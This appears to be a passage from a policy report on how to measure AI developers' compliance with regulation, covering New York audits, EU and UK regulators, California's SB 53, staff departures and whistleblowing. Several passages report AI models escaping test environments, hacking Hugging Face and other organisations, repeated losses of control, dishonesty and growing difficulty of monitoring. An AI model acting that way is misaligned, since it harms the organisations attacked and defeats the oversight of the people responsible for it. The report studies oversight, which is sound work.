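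Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published by early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 documents, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city keeps no public collection, and some employers or auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which erased the earlier evidence unless somebody had saved it. Gerchick and colleagues counted individual audits from any source over 16 months, including software vendors, whereas the earlier study counted employers in a sample, so the difference between 18 and 116 does not show that compliance grew.

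#### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The city had relied mainly on complaints and received very few. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, puts the number at two in two years.

The two complaints may understate how many applicants had grounds to complain. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring software never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An operator told one caller to submit the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.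 To complain, an applicant would also need to know that software had played a part in the decision, and an employer that ignores the law doesn't tell them.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and the public posting. If all 17 were violations, the city's detection rate was at most about 6%, but this figure is rough because nobody has formally established that they were.

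Even this rate applies only to employers that had published something. The city took the 32 companies from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. An employer that used the software and posted nothing was not on those lists, so it had almost no chance of appearing in the city's records.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It may be right, but its methods were unlikely to detect widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. It declined to research why complaints were rare or to set up ways of finding violations without them. If the improvements work, recorded violations should rise even if employers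 behave no worse.

### The EU AI Office's first requests

The EU's enforcement record for general-purpose AI models starts in August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for them. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes the Office's earlier approach as "very cooperative". The lack of formal action before August 2026 is not evidence of good conduct, because the Office could not yet enforce the rules.

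The Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler and the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), or on 29 August according to an article on Mondaq. The earlier date is more likely, since Mätzler's firm represents providers in their dealings with the Office and 29 August was a Saturday.

One set of requests asked developers of advanced models how they secured the models, used outside evaluators and monitored the models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. Some of these companies may not have broken any rule, because the Act gives providers until August 2027 to bring into compliance models that were on the market before August 2025. A provider that ignores a request or answers it misleadingly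 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

By November, the companies had replied to the safety requests and the Office was analysing their answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped test environments, including how many there had been and which had affected Europe. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Office also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

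A researcher who counts enforcement actions should record requests, investigations, findings and fines separately, because a request does not mean that the regulator has found a violation. For example, Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls the European Commission's requests to the two companies an investigation. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission planned to open formal investigations in December or January, and quotes a spokesperson as saying that so far it had only sent requests.

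Officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents to the Commission before these became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). But Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists in November that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. Detection therefore depends on how well a developer monitors its models, as well as on its honesty. According to an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and the EU needs the capacity to verify them.

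A developer's cooperation with the regulator did not reliably indicate safe testing. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the European Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no such offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. On that evidence OpenAI was the more cooperative company, but two months later its models attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, so both companies had problems despite their different dealings with the Commission.

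Whether these incidents count as violations is disputed. Some legal experts argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. If a court disagreed with the official, these incidents could drop out of any count of violations even though the companies had not changed how they test their models.

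### Commitments to the UK data regulator

The UK's record shows how a regulator's method affects the number of cases. In October 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, announced that ten AI developers had "made, or committed to make" changes after two years of supervision. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO had also been supervising an eleventh, xAI, but paused those talks when it opened a formal investigation into xAI's Grok system. That investigation was still under way in October.

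Of the 11 developers, only xAI faced a formal case, but the ICO found weaknesses at others too. TLT's *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026) explains that some had not shown why they needed personal data for training, or had used vague statements such as that training data "may incidentally include personal data". Others had scattered privacy information across several documents. Formal cases alone would not reveal these problems, because the ICO used supervision to obtain promises to fix them.

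The companies responded by publishing new or revised privacy notices, and promised to update their assessments of why they may use personal data and to provide evidence that their safeguards work. Anyone can check the notices, but it is harder to check whether developers now act when a person objects to the use of their data. The phrase "made, or committed to make" includes promises, so the figure of ten does not measure how many companies have changed their conduct. The ICO says it is monitoring their progress, and a later report that separated finished changes from promises would be better evidence.

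Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* treats the announcement with some scepticism and points out that existing law already covered the practices in question. On this view, the ten commitments are partly a record of earlier shortcomings. The ICO acknowledges that current training methods are technically difficult to reconcile with data protection law, so some of the shortcomings may have been hard to avoid. The results are also weak evidence about other developers, because the ICO chose the 11 developers partly for their likelihood of non-compliance.

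Supervision also gives companies a reason to appear cooperative. The ICO says it will continue to work with developers that "engage constructively", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*. This may be a sensible use of a small staff, and it probably fixes some problems faster than a court case would, but it means that whether a company appears on the list of formal investigations depends partly on its manner towards the regulator.

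### Incident reports in California

Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer that discovers a critical safety incident must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), the office will publish its first anonymised summary of these incidents by 1 January 2027, and the attorney general will begin publishing anonymised reports based on whistleblowers' disclosures.

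An incident appears in the summary only if the developer notices it, decides that it meets the legal definition, and reports it. Suppose one developer has 10 reportable incidents, notices 9 and reports them all. Another has 30, notices 5 and reports 4. A reader who judged them by their reports would conclude that the first developer was more than twice as dangerous, although it had a third as many incidents.

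The law defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts if it results in death or bodily injury. Deceptive behaviour counts if a model uses it to subvert the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. California says OpenAI has admitted 80 or more losses of control. If nobody was hurt in them and the models' behaviour did not meet the test for deception, none would have been reportable under these two categories. A summary with few incidents would therefore not show that developers seldom lose control of their models.

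Because the summary will be anonymous, readers won't be able to match incidents to developers or check whether a developer that scores well on some other indicator has fewer incidents. State officials could make that comparison from the original reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to disclose evidence and empowering government bodies to verify it, and says California will need to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

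Recording who discovered each incident would be a useful check. If developers report most incidents before a victim, a journalist or another regulator finds out, their monitoring and reporting probably work fairly well. If outsiders keep finding incidents that developers missed or withheld, the official total is probably much too low. The share of incidents that developers report first wouldn't give the exact number of incidents, but it is harder to misread than the total.

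### Lawsuits, lobbying and endorsements

Companies can oppose a law in several ways, which have different implications for compliance. Because disputes are often more visible than violations, observers may mistake a company that fights regulation for one that breaks the rules.

| Company's position | Example | What it may indicate | Why it is weak evidence about compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sues to overturn a statute | xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data | The company expects the law to be costly or objects to it in principle | A company can obey a law while challenging it |
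| Lobbies for pre-emption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws | OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state AI laws | The company wants uniform rules, weaker rules or both | Compliance with current law is a separate matter |
| Endorses a bill | Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 | The company expects to be able to comply | It may already do what the bill requires |
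| Defends itself against enforcement | OpenAI, after California sued it in November 2026 | Officials believe that the company broke the law | Officials choose which cases to pursue, and may lose |

A lawsuit against a statute can be a sign that the law has some force, because a company has little reason to pay to fight a rule it can safely ignore. Employers that can declare themselves outside Local Law 144 have no need to challenge it in court, so an absence of lawsuits would not show that they accept it. Refusing to sign a voluntary code, as Meta did with the EU's, is different from suing over a statute, because a company that doesn't sign does not take on the code's commitments.

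The effect of pre-emption depends mainly on which duties would replace the state laws. A federal law with stronger testing requirements could reduce risk even if it removed state rules, while a law that only blocked the states would leave developers with fewer duties. OpenAI made a related proposal in an August 2025 letter to California's governor, asking the state to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Such a rule might avoid pointless duplication. It could also reduce the number of state violations without any change in conduct, because some conduct would no longer count as a violation.

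Anthropic already had a safety framework when it endorsed SB 53, so the endorsement was reasonable evidence that it could comply, but little evidence of whether the law would make it do anything new. The company may have supported the bill because it thought the rules were good, because they would bind its competitors, or both.

Support for one bill can also be a poor guide to later conduct. In August 2024 Elon Musk supported SB 1047, an earlier and more demanding California bill, while OpenAI opposed it. A year later, Musk's company xAI launched Grok Code Fast 1 with a dishonesty score above the limit in its own safety framework. One case can't show that endorsements are useless, and nobody could test xAI's compliance with SB 1047 because the governor vetoed it.

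### Why relations may be calm

Valerie Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, studied how people respond to authority in work on nursing homes and taxation. In *Dancing with Tax Authorities* (2003), she distinguished five motivational postures, meaning the ways in which people position themselves towards a regulator:

- Commitment: they believe in the system and feel a duty to support it.
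- Capitulation: they accept the regulator's authority and go along with it, without necessarily believing in its aims.
- Resistance: they doubt the regulator's fairness and openly object.
- Disengagement: they keep their distance and no longer care what the regulator wants.
- Game-playing: they treat the law as something to mould to their own purposes.

Of the five postures, only resistance reliably produces open conflict. The other four can look calm from outside, although they imply very different conduct. Resistance doesn't necessarily mean non-compliance, since someone can object loudly to a tax and still pay all of it. Braithwaite measured these attitudes by asking people about them. But a large developer's employees may disagree with one another, and its public statements go through lawyers, so an outsider should be cautious about assigning it a single posture.

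More than 30 companies that received the EU's requests about training data had neither published the summaries nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Before August, most of them probably appeared to have no trouble with regulators. They may have been disengaged, unaware of the rule or entitled to more time, so their silence was not evidence that they had accepted it.

Game-playing can be especially hard to detect because it need not break any rule. Doreen McBarnet, a British sociologist of law, used the term "creative compliance" for following the letter of a law in a way that defeats its purpose. In the 1980s, for example, some British companies borrowed through businesses that they controlled in practice but that fell just outside the legal definition of a subsidiary. This kept the debts off the group's balance sheet and gave investors a misleading picture of its finances, even though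 the accounts could comply with the law.

An AI developer could do something similar by stopping a training run just below SB 53's computing threshold, if the resulting model was about as dangerous as one just above it. Splitting the business into smaller companies would not help a developer avoid the law's revenue threshold, because affiliates' revenue counts towards it. Under Local Law 144, an employer could give human judgement slightly more weight on paper while recruiters continued to follow the software's score. To detect this, an inspector would have to watch how recruiters made decisions. If the employer really did change the weighting, there might be no violation to detect.

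| Possible reason for calm | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Acceptance | The company reports problems before others find them, and independent checks confirm its account |
| Disengagement | It misses deadlines, avoids talks and answers only formal demands |
| Evasion, including creative compliance | Its models or business arrangements cluster just outside the law's scope, or it reclassifies them when a duty approaches |
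| A weak rule | Companies that comply report little cost and did much the same before the rule |

The same company can fit more than one row. A developer might accept a duty to publish a framework, avoid a duty to report incidents by reading the definition narrowly, and face no conflict over either. It is better to assess a company's relations with its regulator duty by duty than to call the whole company cooperative or hostile. For each duty, a regulator can ask what changed in the company's work after the rule took effect and check the answer against internal records.

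## Departures, open letters and internal reports by staff

Employees see conduct that regulators and outside researchers have to infer. A tester knows whether managers cut a promised month of testing to two days, and an engineer knows whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts. Staff often can't publish what they know, so observers look at whether they resign, sign open letters or report problems inside the company. Staff may do any of these things for ordinary reasons as well as alarming ones.

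The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) offers a way to sort departures, open letters and internal reports. When an organisation gets worse, people can leave (exit) or stay and object (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and more willing to object. If someone simply resigns, managers learn only that the person was unhappy, whereas someone who objects can explain what is wrong.

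Hirschman also argued that the people who care most about quality may leave first. When a state school declines, for example, the parents who would have fought hardest to improve it may move their children to private schools, and complaints die down. Staff complaints at an AI developer could similarly decrease because the critics have left.

Contracts can also stop staff from speaking out. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses that July, while a former Meta director faces a $50,000 penalty each time she breaks hers. Silence from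 former Meta staff is therefore weaker evidence of satisfaction than silence from former Anthropic staff.

### Stated and inferred reasons for leaving

In May 2024 OpenAI lost both leaders of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and then dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. The other, Ilya Sutskever, said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. Leike's departure can be counted as a protest over safety based on his stated reason, but counting Sutskever's as one would be a guess. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had also resigned, told Fortune that OpenAI's staff working on long-term safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

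The departures of 2026 need the same care.

| Who left | Reason given | What observers might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon, who researched how to train models at Anthropic and earlier at OpenAI (September) | Both companies are racing to build superintelligence and acting irresponsibly | Anthropic broke a particular rule or pledge |
| David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports (around the start of October) | OpenAI moves too quickly from one launch to the next to take enough care | The reports were false or incomplete |
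| Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems | None in Arab 48's account | He disagreed with the company about safety |
| Three OpenAI researchers, whom the company dismissed | They leaked sensitive information, according to OpenAI | OpenAI was punishing them for raising concerns |
| Robert O'Callahan, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind, and Joe Benton of Anthropic | None in Punto Informatico's account | Coxon's resignation prompted theirs |

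Coxon's post contained the most sweeping criticism. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt they had to win the race because rivals would be less responsible. His complaint was about the race itself, which a company could take part in while keeping every promise it had made.

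Two current Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported parts of Coxon's account. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (making its goals match what people intend). Such support from current employees is unusual and makes it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee. However, it shows what staff believe about the danger, but not whether the company follows its rules.

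Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI, was the lead writer of the system card for GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi. The card is one of the documents in the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI broke SB 53. Robinson may know whether OpenAI made the risk assessments that critics could not find in the card, but his published criticism was about OpenAI's culture. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation, and to develop a new science of keeping autonomous systems under control, according to Mediafax's *Un responsabil cu siguranța de la OpenAI a demisionat*. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or delays releases when safety requires it, Arab 48 reported.

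A departing employee's account needs a specific claim that someone can check, such as "managers cancelled this test on this date", to be useful as evidence of compliance. The public attention it receives is a poor substitute for such a claim. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public interest in AI risk surged after Coxon's post. The reaction would probably have been much the same whether or not Anthropic was keeping its promises.

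### How many departures to expect

Nikitas (2026), in *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*, lists Coxon and nine other scientists who resigned and issued warnings. The list leaves out people who left without comment and everyone who stayed, so it can't show whether safety staff are leaving unusually fast.

Suppose a safety team has 30 people and 15% of staff in similar jobs leave each year. The expected number of departures is 30 × 0.15 = 4.5. If each person decides independently, the chance of eight or more departures in a year is

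P(X ≥ 8) = 1 − Σ C(30, k) × 0.15ᵏ × 0.85³⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to 7

which comes to about 7%. Eight departures from a particular team would therefore be somewhat surprising. But if a journalist watches ten such teams and writes about whichever has the worst year, the chance that at least one of them loses eight or more people is about 52%.

The answer also depends heavily on the turnover rate. If 25% of comparable staff leave each year, which is possible in a field where rivals compete hard for researchers, a team of 30 will lose eight or more people in nearly half of all years. Departures also aren't independent, because several colleagues may follow a respected manager who leaves. This makes years with very few or very many departures more common than the formula implies.

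If 14 of 30 people left, as Kokotajlo estimated, the formula gives odds of roughly 1 in 26,000 for at least that many departures at 15% turnover. Even allowing for some error in his figures, independent decisions at an ordinary rate can't plausibly explain the loss. The calculation doesn't show which other explanation is right.

### What a cluster of departures can mean

Staff departures may indicate that a governance regime is failing. If managers keep overruling the people who run safety tests, those people may conclude that the company's rules have no force and leave. Their departures are then a sign of weak compliance and also weaken it further, because fewer people remain to object.

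A company can also lose staff because it has started to enforce its rules. Suppose a developer gives its testers the power to delay a launch, and three product managers who used to ignore the testers resign or lose their jobs. Anyone who only counted departures would see this as a bad sign. The jobs of the people who left are more informative than the number, although even dismissals can be hard to interpret when the two sides dispute the reason. The Future of Life Institute's index includes the case of a DeepMind engineer who claims that Google dismissed him for protesting against its military AI work for Israel. Google denies that it dismissed him for his opinions.

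A third explanation is that a rival recruited the person, and knowing where they went helps to test it. Leike, a safety leader at OpenAI, went to Anthropic, so the industry did not lose him. According to Mediafax, Coxon announced that he was leaving the AI industry, which a better offer from a rival can't explain. It would also help to know whether the company filled the empty posts, and how quickly, because replacing eight testers within two months points to a different problem from abolishing their jobs.

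### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace that progress.

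That day, akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, saved a copy of the list under the title *Pacing the Frontier*. The copy has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous.

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The number of signatories had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). These totals don't show which company's staff were most concerned, because that would require knowing how many people at each company had the chance to sign, and Google and Meta employ many people whose work is unrelated to frontier AI. Signatories also included recruiters and sales staff, who may care about the issue but have no special insight into safety testing.

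The staff who signed the letter asked for the means to slow AI development if necessary, but some newspapers and broadcasters reported a stronger request. Gold (2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*) reported that staff had urged the government to slow development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that "they don't want a pause".

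Employers had little reason to object. Anthropic's chief executive signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Anthropic and OpenAI issued supportive statements. Meta declined to comment, and Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that AI development might need to be paced so that society has time to prepare (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). For many employees, then, signing was closer to endorsing company policy than to voice in Hirschman's sense.

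Other letters were riskier to sign. In 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees called for limits on military AI while their employers were reportedly negotiating to take up an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Because employees who oppose a deal their employer wants take that added risk, their signatures are better evidence of conviction.

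"Pacing the Frontier" is good evidence about norms. Senior people at rival companies publicly agreed that the industry should be able to slow down together, and that competition keeps each company from slowing down alone. This fits developers' retreat from pledges to pause unilaterally, which leaves support for a collective slowdown as the surviving norm.

The letter provides almost no evidence about compliance because its only request is to the government, which leaves developers with nothing to comply with. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. If they did, outsiders could at least check whether the mechanisms existed.

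Coxon had signed the letter, and the names of O'Callahan, Chughtai and Engels are also on it. If 15% of the 1,134 signatories leave their jobs in an ordinary year, more than 30 would leave in any ten weeks, so these four departures don't show that signing and leaving are connected. An individual's own account might show a connection, for example that the person left because speaking up had achieved nothing.

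### Why more internal reports can be a good sign

Most concerns that employees raise never become public. An employee who thinks a colleague has falsified a test result can tell a manager, call a hotline or write to the legal department. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch tested whether a large number of such reports is a sign that a company is in trouble.

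Stubben and Welch obtained confidential records from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting hotlines for other firms, and compared the number of internal reports at US listed companies with the lawsuits and government fines those companies later faced. After adjusting for differences such as size, they found that companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. This suggests that the number of reports does not mainly reflect the amount of misconduct.

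The number of internal reports probably depends on staff's willingness to report as well as on the number of problems, just as a regulator's case count depends on detection. Staff use a hotline when they know about it, trust it and expect someone to act. Managers then hear about problems early enough to fix them. A rise in reports after a company improves its hotline can therefore be a good sign, and a regulator should be worried if a large developer has none.

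The study doesn't prove that encouraging reports prevents lawsuits, because well-run companies may both welcome complaints and break fewer rules. Hotlines at ordinary companies also receive many complaints about matters such as harassment and expenses, whereas a regulator of frontier AI mostly wants to hear about skipped tests, stolen model weights and models that escape. These incidents are rarer and have led to few lawsuits so far. A rising number of reports could also mean that conduct has got worse. To tell whether it has, one needs to know how many reports investigators confirmed, how quickly managers acted, and whether employees went to the press or a regulator first.

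### Whistleblowing policies and SB 53

California's SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation if they tell the authorities about a violation of the law or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response.

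The Future of Life Institute scored nine developers' policies from 0 to 10 on 29 items. No item exactly matches a duty in SB 53, but several come close.

| Item scored | Nearest duty in SB 53 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous two-way reporting | Anonymous internal channel | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback within three months | Monthly updates | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
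| Information on reporting to outside authorities | Protection for reports to authorities | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| List of banned forms of retaliation | No retaliation | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Average for the whole policy | None | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral averaged 0.5 or less.

A zero can mean that the institute found no information, so these scores don't establish that anyone broke the law. Anonymous callers may be able to use the "Integrity Line" in OpenAI's policy to report concerns, even though the institute found no evidence of secure two-way communication. But two-way communication matters under SB 53, because a company can't easily send monthly updates to an anonymous caller without it.

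High scores can also mislead. OpenAI received full marks for feedback within three months, but a policy that promised only that would not meet a duty to give monthly updates. Anthropic's zero on the same item is a reason to ask how it delivers the updates, but doesn't prove that it fails to. The institute also relied partly on companies' survey answers, and xAI's answers dated from winter 2025, before the law took effect.

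The companies' own descriptions show some gaps. xAI says its employees can tell government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety", but SB 53 also protects reports of violations that pose no imminent threat. Months after the law took effect in January, Meta told the institute that it was still developing a process for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its safety framework. Its general whistleblower policy, which isn't public, may already cover such reports.

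SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow. Late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Robinson's old job might qualify, but Coxon worked on training models and might not have been covered. A developer could therefore comply fully with the law while many people who see problems have no protection under it.

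The institute gave none of the nine developers credit for measuring whether its whistleblowing system works. It looked for figures such as the share of anonymous reports, the number of retaliation cases and reporters' satisfaction with the outcome. It notes that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish yearly whistleblowing statistics, so confidentiality is not a convincing reason for AI developers to publish nothing. Without such figures, outsiders cannot test whether Stubben and Welch's finding holds for frontier AI.

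### Safety staffing and moves to and from government

Staffing is a sign of how much effort a company puts into its commitments. Anthropic transferred about 150 engineers to safety and compliance work in 2026, which would be expensive to do just for show. The number alone doesn't show how long they will stay, what authority they have or how many people did this work before. Leike's old team at OpenAI had staff but, by his account, too little computing power. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. That is more worrying than a small team at another company, though the reviewers could only judge from what xAI had disclosed.

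People also move between developers and the bodies that oversee or advise on them. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's guide to implementing SB 53 by Ziosi and colleagues, records several such moves in its author notes. One author now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, has joined OpenAI.

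Staff moves between AI developers and regulators can improve compliance if a developer hires someone who knows what the law requires, or if a regulator hires someone who can tell a serious test from a superficial one. They can also weaken oversight if officials go easy on a company they hope to work for. One report's author list can't show which effect is stronger. A better study would follow everyone who left an AI regulator and compare the decisions they had made about their future employers with their colleagues' decisions about the same companies.

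Developers don't appear to publish the basic workforce data that such comparisons need:

- the number of people working on safety and compliance, by team and year
- how many of them leave, and how many go to a rival, a regulator or another field
- turnover in comparable teams that do no safety work
- how many posts stay empty, and for how long

A regulator could collect these figures confidentially without asking companies to reveal anything about their models. Turnover in other technical teams would be especially useful, because a safety team that loses a quarter of its staff in a year is not unusual if engineers across the company are leaving at the same rate.

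## What research on protest movements says about company concessions

Campaigners see less of a company than its employees do, but they often ask for something specific, such as a published safety report, so an observer can check later whether they got it. Sociologists have studied such demands for half a century, first mostly in politics and later at companies. They have found that a company under pressure can respond in many ways besides giving in or refusing.

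### Acceptance and new advantages

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the American sociologist William Gamson compared 53 groups that had challenged powerful opponents in the United States between 1800 and 1945. He judged each group on two measures, acceptance and new advantages, which together give four possible results. Acceptance meant that the opponent came to treat the group as a legitimate representative of its constituents, for example by consulting it, negotiating with it or giving its members formal positions. New advantages meant that those constituents got what the group had sought.

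| Result | Acceptance | New advantages | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | Yes | Yes | A developer negotiates with campaigners and starts publishing test results before each launch |
| Pre-emption | No | Yes | It refuses to meet them but starts publishing the results |
| Co-optation | Yes | No | It gives them seats on an advisory panel and publishes nothing new |
| Collapse | No | No | It ignores them, and the campaign ends |

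Co-optation is easy to mistake for success, because the company will probably announce the panel, while the missing test results attract no attention. Pre-emption can look like failure, because the company publishes test results but has no panel to announce. Neither measure shows that the campaign caused the change, since a company may have planned to publish its results anyway.

Acceptance may also be harder to win from companies than from governments. King (2011) notes that companies leave decisions to a few senior managers and give outsiders fewer conventional ways to influence them. A campaign can therefore change a company's conduct without getting a meeting with the company.

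### More good news after a boycott

McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, studied how companies try to protect their image when campaigners call a boycott. They searched six national newspapers for boycotts of listed US companies between 1990 and 2005 and found 221 with full data. They counted each company's press releases about its good deeds, such as disaster relief or environmental programmes, in the six months before and the six months after the boycott. They did the same for 221 companies that faced no boycott but were similar in size, reputation and earlier press releases of this kind.

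The boycotted companies' average rose from 2.42 releases to 3.37, while the comparison group's fell from 2.61 to about 2.4. McDonnell and King's main estimate, which adjusts for the companies' other press releases, implies that boycotted companies increased their rate by about 58% relative to the comparison group. The increase was larger when newspapers wrote more about the boycott.

The companies issued more releases than before, but none of the later ones mentioned the boycott. The later releases were no longer than the earlier ones and no more likely to announce a donation, and the donations they did announce were no larger. McDonnell and King interpret the increase as an attempt to dilute the bad news without acknowledging the campaigners' complaint.

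Readers can easily mistake this publicity for conduct. For example, a Georgetown University news item, *Boycotts Convince Highly Reputable Companies to Increase Giving*, reported that boycotts lead reputable companies to increase their philanthropy by up to 30%, but the study counted press releases and did not measure total giving. The 30% probably comes from the paper's comparison of companies in the top and middle thirds of a reputation ranking, and it looks too high for that comparison. The paper's coefficient implies a difference of about 9% between neighbouring tiers, and about 31% between the top tier and companies outside the ranking.

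For AI developers, the corresponding indicator is the number of safety announcements after a scandal compared with the number of changes that address its cause. A researcher could count OpenAI's safety announcements before and after its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and list the changes to how it contains models during tests. If only the announcements increased, the company would mainly have been managing its image.

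A comparison group would be much harder to find for AI developers. McDonnell and King mostly avoided matching companies within an industry, because a scandal at one company can damage its rivals' image too. They checked 50 cases against companies in the same industry and got similar results. But there are only a few frontier developers, and after the attack on Hugging Face, regulators also questioned Anthropic about its own models' escapes. Developers also release models so often that a six-month window may contain several launches, each with safety announcements.

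### Committees, reports and later requests

A company's defensive measures can have unintended effects. McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, followed 300 large US companies from 1993 to 2009. They found 210 boycotts, only 22.4% of which ended in a concession. They also counted shareholder proposals on social issues, which investors submit for a vote at annual meetings.

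In the year after a company faced these challenges, each additional one was associated with about 16% higher odds of publishing its first social responsibility report and about 26% higher odds of creating a board committee for social issues. The estimate for reports would narrowly miss the usual 5% significance threshold in a two-sided test. Few of the reports were direct concessions. Investors submitted 194 proposals asking for such reports or for additions to them, but only three companies published their first report in the year after receiving one.

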